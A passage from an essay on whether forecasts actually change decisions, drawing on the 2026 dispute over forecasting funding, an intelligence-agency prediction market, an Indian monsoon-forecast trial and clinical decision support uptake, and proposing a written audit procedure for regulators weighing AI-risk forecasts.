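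For extinction, resilience may avert much less than 30%. If it averted nothing, limits would be the only useful option in the table, and they would be worth having if they had more than a 31% chance of coming in time. A government that fears both kinds of disaster could start with the resilience measures that take longest to build, and give officials emergency powers now so they don't have to wait 18 months for the rest of a law.

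## Checking whether a forecast changed a decision

Calculations of a forecast's value for decisions assume that somebody will act on it. But a government could commission careful forecasts of what each AI law would do, then pass the law it already favoured. In 2026, people who make and fund forecasts argued publicly about how often anyone acts on them.

### The dispute over funding

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a post by a forecaster formerly top-ranked on Manifold, finds hardly any cases where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. It estimates that effective altruism donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and compares this with a malaria charity that has saved about 200,000 lives and campaigns that got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. It argues that forecasters started with a tool and then looked for problems to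 apply it to, and that forecasting feels productive mainly because it is fun.

One of the spending claims was wrong. The post had said that the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, received millions of dollars in funding. The centre replied that most of its income came from clients, and the author accepted the correction.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions, also replied. The institute says its work has informed AI companies' policies for handling more capable models, and that it has advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. The clearest public example is Coefficient Giving's decision to invite proposals for better benchmarks. According to the reply, two findings from the 2022 tournament played a role in that decision. Forecasters expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within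 a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain their disagreements about AI's effects.

The chief executive conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it".

The post is right that outsiders have seen little evidence, but when advice is confidential, they would see little whether or not it worked. The benchmark example is easier to check because the grant programme is public. Even so, "played a role" could mean that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have done nothing, or that it had nearly decided and cited the forecasts as convenient support. The chief executive would rather compare the institute with think tanks, whose effects are also hard to trace. That seems fairer than a comparison with malaria nets, but according to the reply,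 most attempts to measure think tanks' impact have been disappointing too.

A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. One commenter credited forecasts about lab-grown meat with moving millions of dollars to better projects, while another doubted that the forecasts had moved people's views in the right direction. The two could agree that the forecasts changed decisions and still disagree about whether the changes were good.

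A superforecaster who works at the grantmaker Founders Pledge thought it was too early to say whether the spending had been worthwhile, and knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. People interviewed for one of the organisation's grants mostly valued the work behind a forecast, such as finding useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. If they are right, forecasting can help even when the final number changes nothing, though a well-run meeting might bring out the same disagreements for less money.

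Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. A commenter on the post put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. The closure doesn't settle the dispute, because Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund.

### Accurate forecasts that few people used

US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why the market had so little effect. One of them estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it.

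Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews. For example, analysts who had built careers on their expertise had little reason to promote a rival source. Decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56%, and 48% mentioned that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Many interviewees gave more than one reason. Only 8% said that the system was hard to use, and 8% that its reasoning was hard to follow. These percentages are rough, because the researchers mainly asked how to make future projects last and inferred the obstacles from the answers.

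People who sell forecasting have a commercial reason to blame the customer, but their accounts fit what the intelligence officials said. The founder of a company that has run forecasting systems for more than 150 organisations says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, but never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Managers sometimes ignored the results, the founder says, because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake. A former adviser at the British Treasury says that senior officials are likely to send back a briefing as too technical if it contains a raw percentage.

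Better accuracy scores would do little about most of these obstacles. They might help with the third, if someone told the decision makers about the scores.

A regulator is sometimes right to ignore a forecast, because the forecast may leave its estimate of the risk on the same side of its threshold for acting. A regulator neglects a forecast only if the forecast is credible enough to move the regulator's own estimate across that threshold and the regulator carries on as before. Citation counts can't distinguish the two cases. They also miss officials who use a forecast without citing it, and include those who cite one to support a choice they have already made.

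### A randomised trial with farmers

Some of the best evidence that forecasts change choices comes from Indian agriculture, where farmers must decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will start. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) report a trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana. They randomly assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast about 40 days before the rains, 100 to receive nothing, and 50 to be offered insurance.

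The order of the steps matters as much as the randomisation. In the study described in J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, researchers asked every farmer when they expected the rains before delivering the forecast. They returned a few weeks later to ask again, and collected data on planting and income after the harvest. The expectations of farmers who got the forecast were 26% closer to the predicted date than those of farmers in the comparison villages (p = 0.031).

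Farmers responded to the forecast differently depending on what they had expected beforehand. The table compares farmers who received the forecast with farmers in the comparison villages who had similar expectations.

| What the forecast implied | Land cultivated | Farm spending | Crop output | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rains later than expected (bad news) | −22% (p = 0.003) | −10% (p = 0.417) | −25% (p = 0.039) | −$400 (p = 0.089) |
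| Rains about when expected | No change | No change | No change | No significant change |
| Rains earlier than expected (good news) | +21% (p = 0.061) | +31% (p = 0.017) | +22% (p = 0.187) | −$65 (p = 0.850) |

If the researchers had measured only the average change in land, the changes in the first and last groups would have nearly cancelled out, and the forecast would have seemed to have no effect. They could see the effect because they had recorded each farmer's expectations beforehand and had planned to compare the groups.

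Food consumption per person rose by 7% in the forecast villages (p = 0.040), and a broader index of welfare improved slightly. Someone who looked only at profits might have concluded that the forecast was harmful, because heavy floods in July, which the forecast did not cover, destroyed many of the more valuable crops.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue that one season's profits cannot show whether a forecast was worth having, because the evaluator sees only one of the seasons that might have occurred. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield, but the purchase will look like a mistake if it rains after all. The paper therefore recommends testing whether farmers change their decisions, which researchers can usually measure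 more precisely than changes in income. If farmers understand the forecast correctly and choose what is best for themselves, a changed decision shows that they expect to be better off.

The same reasoning applies to AI risk, but the conditions are much harder to meet. The farmers' forecast had been right to within a week in each of the previous ten years, and the farmers would bear the consequences of their choices. An official who reads a 6% estimate of extinction risk has no comparable record to check and may give the number too much weight. If the official then changes a policy, the forecast has had an effect, but it may have been a bad one.

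An evaluator also needs to know what the decision maker would have believed without the forecast. In one part of India, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. A farmer who can see that the rains have not yet started should put the chance at 42%. A forecast of 42% would look like a big improvement on the historical figure, but that farmer would learn nothing from it. AI companies have a similar advantage over outside forecasters, because their staff can see unreleased models. An evaluator should compare a forecast with what those staff believed rather than with a public survey.

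### Medical advice that doctors often ignore

Hospitals are more like regulators than farms are, because the people who receive the forecasts are professionals making decisions for others. Many hospitals use decision support systems, software that turns patients' records into warnings, risk scores or advice. A review of 122 trials of these systems, discussed in a *BMJ* editorial by Sarkar, found modest improvements in the care doctors gave. In the 30 trials that measured patients' outcomes, those outcomes did not improve significantly.

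Often the advice could not help because nobody took it. In a 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, reported by the blog Healthcare Economist, doctors took up the advice 34.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake.

The regulator's broad test was worth $0.96 million per model when the regulator always acted on a flag. If the regulator acted on a random 34.2% of flags, the test would be worth only $0.33 million. Perfect information used that rarely would be worth $0.49 million, about half as much as the imperfect test used every time. With these figures, money spent on getting the regulator to act on flags would do more good than money spent on a better test.

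How a forecast reaches people seems to make a large difference. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) contrasts predictions built into doctors' normal work with alerts that only appear on a screen. In one study of 20,506 patients, a model's predictions triggered prompts for doctors to talk to seriously ill patients about their wishes. The share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The odds of a conversation were 4.4 times as high in the raw figures and 2.6 times as high after adjustment for other factors. Some of that effect may have come from the prompts themselves, which might have worked even with a cruder prediction.

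*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) recommends deciding who will see a prediction, when they will see it and what they can do about it. An AI regulator could do this by requiring officials to consider a current forecast before approving a model. Officials would be less likely to overlook this forecast than one in an annual report, though they could still treat it as a formality.

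Robust decision making needs the same kind of evaluation. The Californian water agency changed its plan after RAND's analysis, but to find out whether the method improved real results, someone would have to compare costs and shortages at agencies that used it with those at similar agencies that did not.

### How to run an audit

A regulator, company or foundation could check its own use of forecasts with a short written record:

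1. **Describe the decision.** Before the forecast arrives, write down the options, who will choose and when.
2. **Record the starting point.** Write down the current probability, the current choice, and the decision threshold with the costs and losses behind it.
3. **Fix the record.** Give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
4. **Record what happened.** After the choice, write down the new probability, the option chosen and any other news that arrived in the meantime.
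5. **Estimate the gain.** If the decision maker switched to taking a precaution, the gain is (new probability − threshold) × the loss that the precaution averts. If they switched to dropping one, reverse the subtraction.
6. **Subtract the cost.** Include staff time, any harm from delay and every forecast that changed nothing.

For example, a regulator might commission forecasts on 20 AI models at a cost of 0.1 each. As before, the safeguard costs 2 and averts a loss of 50 if the model is dangerous, so the threshold is 4%. The regulator initially estimates a 3% chance that each model is dangerous, so it plans to require no safeguards.

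| Estimate after the forecast | What the regulator does | Models | Gain per model | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% or less | Requires no safeguard, as planned | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | Switches to the safeguard | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6% | Requires no safeguard, as planned | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5% | Switches to the safeguard anyway | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The total gain is 2.75 and the forecasts cost 2, so the regulator's net gain is 0.75. If it had reported only its three successes and their cost, the net gain would have looked like 2.7. The audit also shows that the regulator missed a gain of 2 by ignoring two of the forecasts.

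These gains depend on the new estimates being correct, so the audit still has to consider accuracy. If all 20 models really had a 3% chance of being dangerous, each of the four switches would have lost 0.5, for a total loss of 4 including the cost of the forecasts. The audit should report the result under both the old and the new estimates. Readers who distrust the forecasters would still learn how often the forecasts changed a choice, since that doesn't depend on which estimates are right.

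Some of the switches might have happened without a forecast, for example because of a news story. A regulator that makes many similar decisions can account for this by commissioning a forecast for each one, then showing officials a randomly chosen half of the forecasts before they choose. Officials should complete the first three steps for every decision, because writing down a threshold may itself change what they do. If forecasts raised the share of changed choices from 10% to 30%, the regulator would need about 62 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. Product inspections are frequent enough for this, but national AI laws are not. For a single law, a ministry could instead ask several officials to draft recommendations separately and show the forecast to only some of them.

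Confidential work could go through the same process. An outside auditor could read an AI company's draft policy before and after the forecasts arrived, then publish only how many provisions changed and what the forecasts cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's claims about company policies would be much easier to assess if someone had done this.

### How an audit can fail

Without an earlier record of what they intended to do, people may invent their reasons afterwards. An official who required a safeguard because a minister wanted it might sincerely remember being persuaded by a forecast, because that is a more respectable reason. Forecasters who ask clients a year later how useful their forecasts were will hear many such accounts. A dated record shows whether the choice changed but not why, so the auditor should also ask what else happened between the record and the final decision.

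A decision maker can also move the threshold to fit the forecast. Suppose the regulator receives a credible estimate of 6% and doesn't want to act. It could announce that the safeguard would avert only 30% of the damage, not 50%. This would raise the threshold from 4% to 6.7%, so doing nothing would look correct. The revision might be honest, since a forecaster's report can include new information about the safeguard as well as the danger. The regulator should be free to revise, but the auditor should ask for the evidence and calculate the result with both thresholds.

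The hardest case to detect is a forecast commissioned to justify a decision already made. A company that wants to release a model could privately ask five forecasters for a risk estimate and publish only the lowest. If each forecaster has an independent 20% chance of giving an estimate low enough to justify release, the company has a 67% chance of getting at least one. To detect this, an auditor would need a list of every forecast the company commissioned, compiled before any results came in.

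A decision maker who cannot name any forecast that would change their mind is a warning sign. The auditor should ask for one at the second step, before anyone knows the forecast. If the company would release the model whether the forecast was 1%, 10% or 50%, the forecast has no decision value and the auditor can stop there. A company could still name a figure so high that no forecaster was likely to reach it, so the auditor would also have to check whether the figure followed from the company's own estimates of cost and damage.
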